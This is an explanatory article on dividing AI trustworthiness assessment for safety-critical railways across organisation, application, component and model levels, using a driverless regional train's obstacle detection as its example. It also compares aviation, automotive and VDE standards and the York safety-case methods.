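# Allocating AI trustworthiness assessment across organisation, application, component and model levels

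## Trustworthiness, safety evidence and machine learning in brief

AI trustworthiness assessment establishes, and shows to others, whether people can rightly rely on a system that contains artificial intelligence (AI). It matters most for safety-critical systems such as trains, aircraft, cars and medical devices, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Engineers in those industries have long experience of showing that conventional software is safe enough to use, but most of their methods depend on programmers turning written requirements into code. Machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples, largely removes that step, so engineers need other kinds of evidence.

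Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", following the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24028. This definition requires that someone be able to check whether expectations are met, but it does not specify whose expectations count. Passengers, rail operators and regulators will have different expectations, which also vary with the sector, the product and the data. For conventional computing, the attributes that make up trustworthiness were mainly reliability, security, privacy and usability. For AI, Ladj and Boussif follow the computer scientist Jeannette Wing in adding fairness, accountability, explainability and robustness, which is steady performance when the inputs vary. They propose that railways divide the assessment among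 four levels: the organisation, the application in its operating environment, the component and the trained model.

### A driverless regional train

Railways grade automation from GoA 1, where a driver runs the train under technical supervision, to GoA 4, where no staff are aboard. Driverless metros already run in protected environments. Regional lines, however, cross open country, where a tree can fall on the rails or a child can wander onto them, so a driverless train there needs another way to detect these hazards.

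The German research project safe.trAIn worked out how a regional train might do this. Zeller (2025) describes the design in *safe.trAIn*. The train carries lidar (which measures distance with laser light), a camera, a satellite positioning receiver and a digital map. Several detectors process the sensor data in parallel. Some are learned, and one is a conventional algorithm without AI. Other modules locate the track and the train. A fusion stage merges the results, and an obstacle handler determines whether something on the line requires a reaction. If it does, the train's control system applies the brakes. Monitors check the components during the journey. The operator handles disturbances and emergencies from a remote control centre, in place of on-board staff.

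*Beyond object identification* (2024), a study of how train drivers judge collision risk, separates detection (something is there), recognition (it is a human) and identification (it is a worker in a safety vest). It then adds the decision whether the object poses a risk. A train needs to brake for a worker between the rails but may not need to for one standing clear of the line. A train's detector must therefore tie each obstacle to the train's own track, as *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) points out. The detector also works over different distances from a car's.

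Zeller gives the train a safety target of roughly 1% probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function fails on an occasion when it is needed. The project chose this measure because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. In terms of test results it is

PFD = 1 − recall = FN / (TP + FN),

where TP counts the obstacles the system found and FN those it missed. If 200 test scenarios contain a person on the track and the system misses two of them, the result is 1%. The formula takes no account of false alarms, so a train that braked constantly would score a perfect zero. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, accordingly list the avoidance of unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal of its own, beside the recognition of dangerous objects and of people in the train's path.

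No such train carries passengers on the basis of this work. The German standards institute DIN, a project partner, describes a concept that the partners checked in a virtual test field. Other projects are handling hardware trials. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set*, which includes six lidars, is to be fitted to a Siemens Mireo train and a Stuttgart suburban train. DLR's *RemODtrAIn* combines AI obstacle detection with remote driving.

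### Hazards, requirements and the safety case

Safety engineers start from hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, such as a train approaching a person its sensors have not detected. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the EU's AI Act uses the word in this sense (European Commission, *Article 3*). On European railways, according to Ladj and Boussif, assessors define the system, identify its hazards, analyse the consequences and use a stated principle to decide which risks are acceptable. They then derive safety measures and requirements, which they assign to particular functions, systems or operating rules.

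A requirement states what a system or a part of it must do, precisely enough for someone to check. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, derive one for a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. They start with a tolerable number of missed signs per thousand miles, set for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver. From this and the number of signs the car will pass in that distance, engineers can work out the tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera delivers many frames as the car approaches, giving several chances to detect each sign, and the car's speed and braking performance determine the distance at which detection must succeed. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of the frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres on the planned path. The derivation does not depend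 on the kind of algorithm the detector uses. The wording still needs care, because an average of 95% over all signs would allow a detector to miss one sign in twenty completely.

Any such figure holds only for the conditions set out in the operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the lines, speeds, weather, light and objects the system is meant to cope with. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, treat the ODD as the basis for the system's requirements, tests and safety case. They point out that fog and heavy rain matter a great deal to a regional train but hardly at all to a vehicle inside a factory. In one safe.trAIn set-up, even a shopping trolley lay outside the ODD, and a monitor had to flag it as not covered by the specification.

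A safety case consists of a claim about the safety of a system in a particular context, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. For the train, the top claim might be that obstacle detection is acceptably safe on a named regional line. Engineers break this into narrower claims (the detector meets its target in rain, the brakes respond in time) until each is small enough for a test report, an analysis or a review record to support it. Many draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram with boxes for claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence. Paterson and colleagues stress that the argument holds only where its assumptions are true. If the same train is moved to a line with sharper curves, the evidence may no longer support the claim.

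### How developers make a model

The learned detectors on the train come from supervised learning, which works from examples with known answers. Paterson and colleagues write the training set as

T = (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

Each x is an input, here an image, and each y is its label, for example the outline of a person and the word "person". A single high-definition colour frame consists of more than six million numbers. The method assumes that some unknown function f connects inputs to labels, and the aim is to find a function h that approximates f. A loss function measures how far h's outputs are from the labels, and a training algorithm adjusts h's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the loss on the training set small. In a neural network, most of these parameters are called weights. The function h must also produce accurate labels for images outside the training set,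 which machine-learning developers call generalisation.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides machine learning development into four stages. In data management, developers collect examples, convert them to a common format, label them and create additional ones where real examples are too rare or dangerous to obtain, such as images of people in front of moving trains. In model learning, they select a type of model and a loss function, run the training and set the hyperparameters, which control the training algorithm and which training itself does not adjust. In model verification, they test whether the model meets its requirements on new data and sometimes prove particular properties mathematically. In deployment, they integrate the model with conventional software and hardware, then monitor and update it. If any stage fails, developers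 go back, often as far as collecting more data.

The stages need separate data. Developers fit a model's parameters on training data. They usually train many candidate models, compare them on tuning data and keep the best. The tuning data are then unsuitable for a final check, because if forty candidates are equally good, the one with the top score leads only by luck and its score overstates its performance. Verification data give a fairer figure because the developers have not used them. Paterson and colleagues allow the development team a further internal test set for judging release candidates, but withhold the verification data until the team considers the model finished.

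### Two meanings of "validation"

Machine-learning developers usually call the tuning data the "validation set", but to an engineer, validation means showing that a finished system does what its users need in its intended use. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish the two senses in a footnote, describing the first as a frequent check by the development team to calibrate training and the second as an independent assessment. Regulators have not agreed on one set of terms either.

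| Source | Fits the parameters | Guides choices during development | Checks the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashmore and colleagues | Training data | Part of the training set, held back for "model validation" | Verification data |
| Paterson and colleagues | Training data | Validation data, then internal test data | Verification data |
| AI Act (European Commission), wording before the July 2026 amendment | Training data | Validation data | Testing data |
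| FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) | Training data | Tuning data | Test data |

The last row comes from draft guidance by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. The FDA reserves "validation" for objective evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use, and advises manufacturers not to use the word for training or tuning in their applications. The guidance was still a draft in April 2026, when the head of the agency's device centre said a final version was planned, according to MedTech Dive.

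The confusion can affect how much weight a failure rate deserves. According to Zeller, the project will determine the train's probability of failure on demand from "validation data with ground truth", meaning data with known correct answers. An engineer will take "validation data" to mean data for assessing the finished system, which is evidently the intention. Under the AI Act's definition, the term means data for tuning, and a 1% failure rate would be much weaker evidence if the data had helped to select the model.

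### Where the usual chain breaks

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers refine high-level requirements into detailed ones, programmers write code for each, and testers check the code against the requirements. An assessor can trace these steps in either direction, for example from a rule that a train must brake above a certain speed to the specific lines of code that implement it and the tests that exercise them.

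A learned detector has no comparable lines for "recognise a person". Thomas and Conrad observe that ordinary requirements on the computer and the algorithm can still follow the traditional route, but that the perception requirements, which are the majority, are implicit in the data sets. Ashmore and colleagues go further, saying that the data "encode the requirements". In one of their examples, whoever labels an image of someone walking astride a bicycle decides whether that person is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The labeller is then writing a small part of the specification, perhaps without knowing it, and two people labelling the same images may well write different specifications.

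*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares machine learning with DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, and finds gaps in three places. Thomas and Conrad apply the analysis to trains.

DO-178C calls for traceability, which means linking every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which a training algorithm sets, and engineers cannot in practice match individual weights to individual requirements.

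**Test coverage.** Testers normally check that every requirement has a test and that the tests together run all the code. Code that no test reaches may contain a function that no requirement specifies. Code coverage is informative for conventional programs because they branch, running different instructions depending on whether a condition holds. A typical neural network performs the same additions and multiplications on every image, just with different numbers. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input executed all the code, so the network fully met the coverage criterion but the testers learned almost nothing about its behaviour.

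To verify conventional software, reviewers read the detailed requirements and design and check that they are accurate and consistent. They cannot check a machine learning model's several million weights by reading them. Testing with data sets can replace part of this review, but only for inputs similar to those tested.

To narrow some of these gaps, Thomas and Conrad favour dividing the ODD into many small, closely described domains, such as a person on straight track at dusk in rain. Each domain gets its own requirement and tests, and engineers check that the training data represent it. This restores part of the link between requirements and tests, but code coverage still has no generally accepted equivalent for neural networks.

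Dmitriev and colleagues instead treat the trained model as the detailed requirement from which programmers write the code, and show that a developer can then satisfy DO-178C at Level D, the second lowest of its five levels. This works because Level D sets no objectives for detailed requirements, so nobody has to trace or review the weights. The method therefore suits functions whose failure has limited consequences, but not obstacle detection on a driverless train.

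## The four levels and the work assigned to each

An assessor who cannot trace a safety requirement into a network's weights has to look for evidence in test results, in the sensors and computers around the network, in how the train runs on a particular line, and in the companies that build and operate it. Ladj and Boussif sort this evidence into four levels in a scheme they presented at a conference in Stavanger in June 2025. They describe the scheme as the foundations of a framework, with several steps still to work out.

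Ladj and Boussif start from the way railways already handle risk. The European standard EN 50126 sets out a risk assessment process that engineers use mainly for safety but also for reliability, availability and maintainability. Engineers apply it to all four by widening the definition of risk, so that a train that keeps breaking down goes through the same steps as a train that might derail. Ladj and Boussif propose widening the definition again to cover hazards particular to AI, which would let a railway company keep its existing process. The analogy works better for availability than for explainability. Availability has an obvious unit, the share of planned hours in which a train is fit for service, but explainability has no equally settled one, which makes it harder to say when a lack of it has become acceptable.

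### What belongs to each level

The organisation level covers the bodies that develop or operate AI. For a driverless train, these include at least the railway operator, the train manufacturer and the supplier of the detection software. Ladj and Boussif argue that trustworthiness depends on an organisation's practices, governance and culture as well as on its product. They ask each organisation to set up an AI management system centred on trustworthiness and data governance, and regard ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for such systems, as the main support. The organisation then tracks high-level attributes through key performance indicators and improves them where it can. One indicator might be unexplained emergency stops per thousand kilometres. The inputs are laws, company policies and reports from trains in service, and the outputs are procedures, responsibilities and a running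 record of performance.

At the application level, analysts look for hazards that could arise when the AI system runs in its operating environment. Because these hazards depend on operating conditions, analysts often word the goals as the absence of something, such as freedom from collisions. They can use published catalogues of AI risks as prompts. Ladj and Boussif cite one that lists 314 risk categories in four groups, but one group, content safety, is mostly irrelevant to trains, and no general catalogue will include a hazard as specific as a child hidden behind a signal post on a curve. The analysts then judge the risks and choose measures as in any railway risk assessment, and these measures become goals and requirements for the levels below.

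The component level covers a generic AI system with its software, sensors and computing hardware. Ladj and Boussif give an object recogniser and an energy optimiser as examples. A component team receives requirements from the application level and should return evidence about the assembled equipment. The text describes no separate procedure for this level. It assigns performance and intrinsic technical properties to the lower levels together, then discusses the model.

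Earlier work at Railenium, the French railway research institute where Ladj works, suggests what a component assessment would need to examine. In *Enhancing Autonomous Train Safety Through A Priori-Map Based Perception*, Mahtani, Chouchani and colleagues (2022) describe a neural network that labels each point in a lidar scan as rail, vegetation, overhead line and so on. The system combines these labels with a map of the railway. The team expected this to raise confidence in the network's output, as redundant equipment does. A test of the network alone cannot measure that gain or reveal the harm from an outdated map or a scan matched to the wrong place.

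The model level covers the trained algorithm and its development, from data management through training to verification. Assessors use measurements such as accuracy and precision, and less numerical quality-process checks. Ladj and Boussif want developers to build these checks into each stage, looking at attributes suited to that stage, such as balanced data before training. Developers start with data and technical requirements and produce a model, its test results and a record of how they made it.

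### From three levels to four

Railway engineers are used to nested levels. *EN 50126-2:2017*, the safety part of the standard, applies to complete railway systems and to their subsystems and components, including those that contain software. A separate level for learned software is newer. Bocault (2024), writing on how safety authorities view machine learning, notes that driverless metros have run since the 1980s, starting in Kobe and Lille, and that machine learning is part of what makes a driverless train on an open line so different from those metros.

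The Railenium researchers developed their division in steps. In 2022, Mahtani and colleagues separated an "autonomous system level", where engineers set safety objectives and trace them, from an "AI technique level" of formal verification, simulation and trials on a closed course. *A safety assurance methodology for autonomous trains* (2023), by Abhimanyu Tonk, Boussif and three others, is the direct predecessor of the four levels. Thomas and Conrad summarise its three levels as the overall train system, the systems that use machine learning (including the perception system) and the machine learning software itself. The method assigns safety engineering activities and technical approaches to each level. Four of the five researchers also published a related framework for safety cases in *Graphical safety assurance case using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* (Chelouati, Boussif and colleagues,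 2023).

Ladj and Boussif cite the 2023 method for their hierarchy, but the two versions differ below the organisation level. The older version has the whole train at the top, while the newer one has an AI application, such as obstacle detection, which is only one function of a train. An assessor who works strictly within that application could overlook how it interacts with the doors, the brakes or another AI function. The train is still part of the scheme, though without its own level, because Ladj and Boussif say that the assessment should form part of the assessment of the overall railway system.

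The organisation level extends the assessment from a product to the people who make and run it. A test report describes one version of a detector, while an assessment of the supplier can also cover what will happen to the next version, who may approve it and whether anyone will follow up a report of a missed obstacle. The organisation-level assessment continues while the train is in service and includes attributes such as accountability, which no one can measure by testing a camera and a network.

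An organisation does not contain applications in the way that an application contains components and a component contains a model. Engineers can divide a numerical target for an obstacle detection application among its parts. A railway company, however, may operate dozens of applications, and a single application may depend on five companies. A good result for one supplier's management therefore supports many applications a little, but cannot replace a detection test on any of them.

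*Towards applying STPA to autonomous railway systems* (Tonk, Boussif and El-Koursi, 2025), from the same research group, connects companies and trains differently. It uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a control problem. Analysts diagram who or what controls each process, then identify which commands, or missing commands, could lead to harm. A full diagram has five layers, from legislatures and regulators through company management and operations management to the operating process. Each layer sends commands to the one below and receives feedback from it, so a company can appear above a train without the train being treated as part of the company. So far the group has drawn the operational and technical part for trains at grade of automation 2 (GoA 2), where the system controls traction and braking with a driver in the cab. It plans to add the non-technical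 layers and the driverless grades.

### High-level and low-level attributes

Ladj and Boussif also divide the attributes of trustworthiness into high-level and low-level ones. High-level attributes, such as safety, security and fairness, are sociotechnical because they depend on people and institutions as well as equipment. They are also more domain-specific. Railway safety involves collisions, derailments and people on platforms, while safety in radiology involves missed tumours. Low-level attributes, such as robustness and reliability, are technical and more generic. An engineer might test robustness by adding noise to an image and measuring how much the network's output changes. The procedure is much the same for a track camera and a hospital scanner.

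The links between the two groups are many-to-many. Safety may draw on robustness, explainability and reliability, while explainability can support safety, security, transparency and ethical alignment. If a detector reports a person where there is none, finding out which part of the image caused the report may help engineers correct the fault, recognise a deliberate attack on the camera or explain the incident to a regulator. Several of an assessor's claims can therefore rest on the same test. If the explanation method later proves unreliable, all the claims that rely on it become weaker, even if they appear in different chapters of the file.

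Improving one attribute can also damage another. If developers lower the confidence at which the detector reports a person, it will miss fewer people but raise more false alarms. The change helps prevent collisions but makes the train harder to operate, and operability is among the application-level concerns that Ladj and Boussif list. The effect on safety is also mixed, since sudden braking after a false alarm can throw standing passengers to the floor.

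Ladj and Boussif recommend a catalogue from the French research programme Confiance.ai as a source for the links. They give no weights or formulas and say only that one attribute may support another. An assessor judging safety can use the mapping as a reminder to look at robustness, but not to determine how much robustness is enough. Averaging the low-level scores would not determine that either, because a very reliable computer does not make up for a network that fails to detect children.

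### Why requirements pass down and results pass up

Ladj and Boussif describe the assessment as iterative, with top-down and bottom-up work at all levels. The top-down work is necessary because a model's score has no meaning for safety on its own. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, states as a principle that safety can be considered meaningfully only within the wider system and its operating context.

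Ladj and Boussif give accuracy and precision as example measurements. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and precision is the share of alarms that are right. If 100 images in a test set of a million show a person on the track, a model that correctly reports one of these people and nothing else has an accuracy of 99.99% and a precision of 100%, but misses the other 99 people. The model team can learn that it needs to measure misses only from an analysis of the application, where a missed person is the main hazard.

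The application also determines how good the result must be. Zeller's target for the regional train is a probability of failure on demand of about 1%, and engineers have to divide it among the parts. As an invented example, suppose they allow a 0.2% chance that the sensors fail to capture a usable view of the obstacle, a 0.7% chance that the recognition software misses it in a usable view, and a 0.1% chance that the obstacle handler does not react to a correct report. The function fails if any of these steps fails, so the total is

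1 − (1 − 0.002)(1 − 0.007)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

The allocation must also take account of protection outside the AI. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), a report from the European research project R2DATO on automatic train operation (ATO), begins by identifying the safety barriers that railways already have. One of them is automatic train protection, an independent system that keeps trains from overspeeding. The analysts took these barriers into account when they set safety integrity levels, which are graded targets for dependability, for three automation modules. Because the barriers date from manual operation, the analysts also had to evaluate how effective each would be on an automated train. A model team working alone could not have derived these targets, because it does not build or test most of the barriers.

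Teams then have to report their results back to the higher levels. In the invented example, verification might show that the trained model misses 2% of people instead of the permitted 0.7%, which would bring the total for the function to about 2.3%. The developers could collect more data and retrain. The component team could rely on the conventional detector that runs in parallel, which would need to catch at least 65% of the people the model misses. The application team could lower the train's speed or exclude the conditions in which most of the misses occur. Each solution changes requirements elsewhere, so the teams have to repeat part of the analysis.

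Thomas and Conrad expect such revisions to be normal. They judge that measures applied to a single machine learning component can reach only the lower grades of safety integrity, which are not enough for most safety-critical uses. Designers then have to compensate in the architecture, for example with a conventional checker or a second, dissimilar network.

Tests at the lowest level can also uncover hazards that nobody listed at the higher levels. Programmers of conventional software know which cases their code handles, but a learned detector may turn out to miss people who are crouching, even though no requirement mentioned posture. Analysts at the application level then need to ask how often people crouch on this railway line and why (track workers do so routinely). *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), a paper from the safe.trAIn project,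 therefore describes a process in which the safety work draws on both train engineering and model development. The team completes the safety argument only when it has the results of the failure analysis and the detailed design, including the model's design.

Someone must also translate the results for readers without expertise in machine learning. In EPSF's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a working group at the French railway safety body considered how such systems might gain authorisation. The group stated that the body had no expertise in machine learning, and it hoped for a dialogue between specialists in that field and in railway safety. A miss rate per image will mean little to railway safety specialists until engineers convert it into the chance that a train fails to stop for a person.

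### The driverless train at all four levels

The table below applies the scheme to the regional train. Ladj and Boussif use obstacle detection as an example of an application but do not develop it. They name a responsible party only at the organisation level, so the other entries in the last column are one plausible arrangement, which contracts and national law could change.

| Level | Question | Activity | Evidence | Responsible party |
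|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Do the companies control how they build, change and operate the system? | Run an AI management system, govern data, follow indicators in service | Procedures, competence records, audit reports, trends in the indicators | Management of the operator and of each supplier |
| Application | Is the risk of hitting a person or object on this line acceptable? | Define the ODD, identify hazards, judge risks, set targets | Hazard analysis, scenario tests and track trials of the whole function | Railway operator with the train manufacturer |
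| Component | Do the sensors, computers and software together report obstacles early enough? | Divide the target among the parts, integrate them, test the assembly | Architecture analysis, integration tests, hardware failure data | Supplier of the detection system |
| Model | Does the network recognise people in images that its developers have not used? | Collect and label data, train, tune, verify | Data records, miss rates on verification data, robustness tests | Machine learning team, with separate staff holding the verification data |

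The operator is responsible for the train but may have no access to the supplier's images or network. If so, its case for the application depends partly on evidence it cannot inspect, so the contract has to state which records the supplier will hand over and who may audit the rest. The safe.trAIn process also requires an independent review of the finished safety case, and the reviewers will need the same access.

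### Where the boundaries blur

Ladj and Boussif class an obstacle detection system for autonomous trains as an application, an object recognition system as a component, and a neural network for object detection as a model. The context of use separates the application from the component. "The unit recognises an adult at 200 metres in daylight" is a claim about the component, while "the train will stop before it reaches an adult on this line" is about the application, because it depends on speed, gradient, brakes and sight lines. If a railway put the same recogniser on a track inspection vehicle to look for missing bolts, the recogniser would be part of another application, with different hazards.

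One recogniser can serve several applications on the same train. In a chapter of DLR's *Proceedings of the 5th SmartRaCon Scientific Seminar* (2023), Insaf Sassi and Boussif collected more than 60 perception tasks of drivers and on-board staff from standards, drivers' handbooks and research, and grouped them into ten AI functions. Obstacle detection covers things that enter the space the train needs to pass. Detecting people and animals beside the track belongs to a separate function, monitoring the external environment. When a worker steps from the verge onto the rails, the camera and the network may operate exactly as before, but detecting the worker is now part of obstacle detection, and a miss is far more dangerous.

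Few components are fully generic, however. A camera mounted high on a locomotive has a different view of the track from one mounted low on a railcar. Sassi and Boussif include positioning and a map in the perception unit, and the map describes a particular network. An operator can reuse evidence about a component on another train only if the supplier states assumptions like these and the operator checks them. Components can also contain other components. The regional train has several detectors whose results go through a fusion stage, and a team could reasonably assess each detector, the fused system or both. Terms also differ between papers, and what Thomas and Conrad call an "ML component" is often closer to what Ladj and Boussif call a model.

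Ladj and Boussif's descriptions of the levels do not mention the human operator. What operators do while the train is running fits naturally at the application level. In the control diagram by Tonk and colleagues, the driver and the automatic system are both controllers, and dispatchers and supervisors exchange instructions and reports with them. Tonk and colleagues identify mode confusion as a danger, in which the driver makes an error because they are unsure which mode of automation is active. The remote operator of the regional train would need a similar analysis, covering for instance what happens if the video link drops while the operator is deciding whether the train may proceed. Training, staffing and working hours belong to the organisation level, because they affect every train the operator supervises.

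Removing the driver also leaves duties other than obstacle detection to be reassigned. Sassi and Boussif's list includes smelling fire or an overheated component, hearing unusual noises and feeling vibration. Other sensors can take over some of these tasks. Unless somebody compares the complete list with the new train's functions, every AI application could pass its assessment while one of the driver's former duties is assigned to none of them.

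Data are even harder to place. Ladj and Boussif put data management inside the model's development and data governance at the organisation level. In practice, the data also depend on the other two levels. The application determines which situations the data must show, such as snow, tunnels or people in safety vests, and the component's lenses and mounting positions determine what the images look like. A data set can be complete and well balanced by the model team's standards and still come from the wrong camera. This is as true of verification data as of training and tuning data. The model team uses the verification score, but only people who know the line can judge whether the images represent it.

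Shared data sets complicate responsibility further. In *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents images from a rail test centre in Görlitz, developers are expected to build person detection for driverless trains by applying machine learning to shared data. Europe's Rail's *D7.4* (2026) describes a joint campaign within R2DATO to collect and annotate recordings from operating railways, partly for a public data set. Europe's Rail's *D7.5* (2026) documents the project's tools for turning annotated recordings into AI functions. A supplier who trains on such data has not chosen the locations or instructed the labellers. An assessor will therefore need records from the organisations that did, and may find that none of them has a duty to the railway operator.

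### What the scheme leaves open

Ladj and Boussif leave the principles and criteria for accepting risk outside the scope of their paper, but suggest that railways might adapt their existing principles to AI. Until someone does so, an analyst can follow every step at the application level and still have no agreed way to decide which risks need further measures.

They also leave open how AI management should relate to the safety management system that railway companies already operate. One option is to make trustworthiness part of both, but at the least they want companies to define how the two interact. For example, the AI team may see a retrained obstacle detector as a routine update with a better average score. But the new version might perform worse on one rare but dangerous kind of obstacle, and European rules require a formal risk assessment for a significant change that affects safety.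 The company has to settle in advance who decides whether the update is significant and who can block it. Otherwise, each department may assume that the other will check, and the new version could reach the train without a proper assessment.

As of the 2025 paper, the scheme had not been tested on a real application. Ladj and Boussif propose to refine it and then validate it on cases such as obstacle detection and track inspection. R2DATO, one of the projects Boussif contributes to, provides some of the material, since its safety analysis sets requirements from above and its data work supplies trained functions from below. A useful trial would give the same system to assessors with and without the four levels and compare the faults they find. It would also require deciding exactly what to do at the component level.

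## How standards, regulators and laws divide the same evidence

Outside the railways, standards bodies for electrical engineering, cars and aviation have their own ways of dividing this evidence, and the EU's AI Act spreads related duties over companies, systems and data. The boundaries differ. For example, a supplier might test its recognition network together with the code that crops and rescales the camera images. In Ladj and Boussif's scheme, the result lies somewhere between model and component evidence. Under a German assessment catalogue, the test would count as one of the "AI component", even if it ran on an office computer. Under the draft aviation standard, the assessed unit includes hardware, which this test would leave out. An assessor who wants to reuse such a result has to know which division the supplier followed.

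### Levels that follow the design

The German electrical engineering association VDE publishes VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a series of guides for "autonomous/cognitive" systems, which perceive their surroundings, decide what to do and act. VDE modelled the lifecycle on IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic equipment. In July 2025 it published new editions of the parts on the solution, system and technology levels, including *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025). Putzer and Wozniak explained the thinking behind these levels in *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* in October 2020, so some details may have changed.

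VDE divides management, which supports all the other work, into duties at company level, during the project and after release. The first design level is the solution level, which covers the system, its users and everything it interacts with. Putzer and Wozniak consider this level the main source of hazards, because most arise only when someone puts a system into an environment. Developers first describe the system from the outside, including how it shares tasks with its user. For the driverless train, they would decide at this stage whether the train or the remote operator chooses to continue after an emergency stop. They then list the skills the system needs, such as detecting an object, determining whether it is on the train's track and choosing a braking response.

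The system level connects this description to particular technologies. Engineers can apply it repeatedly, first to the train, then to the detection system, then to a single camera unit, so one VDE level may contain several layers of design. At each step they trace the trustworthiness requirements to the parts that must meet them.

At the technology level, VDE treats AI as a third technology beside hardware and software. It therefore refers developers to existing standards for hardware and conventional software, and introduces the "AI blueprint" for AI. Putzer and Wozniak distinguish AI from software because a network's requirements are implicit in its data and the work calls for different tools and skills. They acknowledge that choosing a learning algorithm is a little like choosing a programming language, and that deciding how many layers a network has is a little like designing a software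 architecture.

A blueprint is a template for developing one kind of AI. A blueprint for neural networks would be of little use for A* search, a route-finding method that involves no training. In Putzer and Wozniak's example for supervised learning, developers prepare the data, design and train the network, check the training, verify that the network performs its function and deploy it, with separate data sets for training, validation and testing. The steps may differ between blueprints, but all blueprints connect to the system level in the same way. The system team supplies the requirements and a trustworthiness performance level (TPL), a single grade for how demanding they are. The AI team returns the finished element with an uncertainty confidence indicator (UCI), which expresses how much trustworthiness the team's methods and measurements have achieved.

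This gives the system team a clear contract with the AI team, if everyone knows how to compare the indicator with the required level. In 2020, Putzer and Wozniak left the full definition of the indicator to later papers. A single value could also hide the conditions in which a network is weak. A recogniser that is excellent at noon and poor at dusk might get the same value as one that is fairly good all day, and a railway with many evening trains would need to tell them apart.

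*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (version 1.1, July 2026), sets out a University of York method for building safety cases. It calls each step in the breakdown of a design a "tier", and a project has as many tiers as its design needs rather than a fixed number of levels. At every tier, engineers argue that the design addresses each safety requirement and that they have dealt with any dangerous failures the design itself might introduce.

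They can show that a requirement is addressed with evidence at the same tier, with requirements at the next tier down, or with both. If A(r, n) means that requirement r is addressed at tier n, E(r, n) means that direct evidence at that tier shows it, and r₁ to rₖ are the requirements that engineers derive from r, then

A(r, n) = E(r, n) or [A(r₁, n+1) and … and A(rₖ, n+1)],

where "or" includes the case in which both sides hold. The same rule applies at tier n+1, and the chain ends only where every branch has reached direct evidence.

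On the regional train, tier 1 might contain the requirement that the train stop before it reaches a person on the track. Engineers could test this directly by driving the train towards dummies on a test line. They could also derive tier 2 requirements for the detection system and the brakes. From the detection requirement, they could then derive a tier 3 limit on how many people the recogniser misses, and verification data would provide evidence that the recogniser stays within it. Merging camera and lidar results at tier 2 also creates a new possible failure, in which the fusion stage discards a correct lidar detection because the camera detected nothing.

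Read literally, the rule allows engineers to support the tier 1 requirement entirely with tests at lower tiers. Those tests are adequate support only if the requirement was broken down correctly. If nobody allocated time for sending a detection to the brakes, the recogniser, the obstacle handler and the brakes could each pass their tests and the train could still stop too late. Hawkins and colleagues guard against this by asking for a separate argument that engineers have correctly derived and allocated the requirements at each tier, and by assuming a safety process in which engineers verify the system at each stage of integration.

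SACE also requires an argument that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its intended operating conditions, for example when snow covers a line that the ODD describes as clear. It does not cover the trained model, for which Hawkins and colleagues refer engineers to AMLAS, York's companion method for machine learning. Nor does it cover safety management after deployment or groups of cooperating autonomous systems, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given.

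Flexible tiers suit a design like the regional train's, in which several detectors feed a fusion stage that is itself part of a larger function. They also make projects harder to compare. "Tier 3" might mean a complete camera unit in one safety case and a neural network in another, whereas Ladj and Boussif's labels at least indicate what kind of thing an assessor is examining.

### Fitting learned functions into car and aircraft standards

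Car and aircraft engineers already have detailed safety standards for electronics and software, and their AI standards mostly fill gaps in these. For cars, the main addition is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which can later become a full standard. It supplements ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun.

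Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers still identify hazards for the whole vehicle. They allocate safety requirements to the AI system, refine them for its components and models, and assemble the results into an assurance argument. The specification covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements. It also has sections on safety management and on measures during operation.

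ISO/PAS 8800 gives data sets their own lifecycle, with requirements, design, verification, maintenance and a safety analysis. Ladj and Boussif place data management inside the model's development, which makes it easy to treat a data set as just raw material for the model. When a data set has its own requirements, an assessor can check whether it contains enough examples of crouching track workers before anyone trains a network on it. An outside supplier of recordings can also take responsibility for meeting those requirements.

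Regulators who approve vehicles may eventually ask for similar evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026) records a working-group proposal of 27 May 2026 for AI in regulated vehicle safety systems. The proposal recommends requirements on data sets, test criteria, thresholds and continuous work throughout the vehicle's life. It also recommends analysing AI risks that existing standards do not cover.

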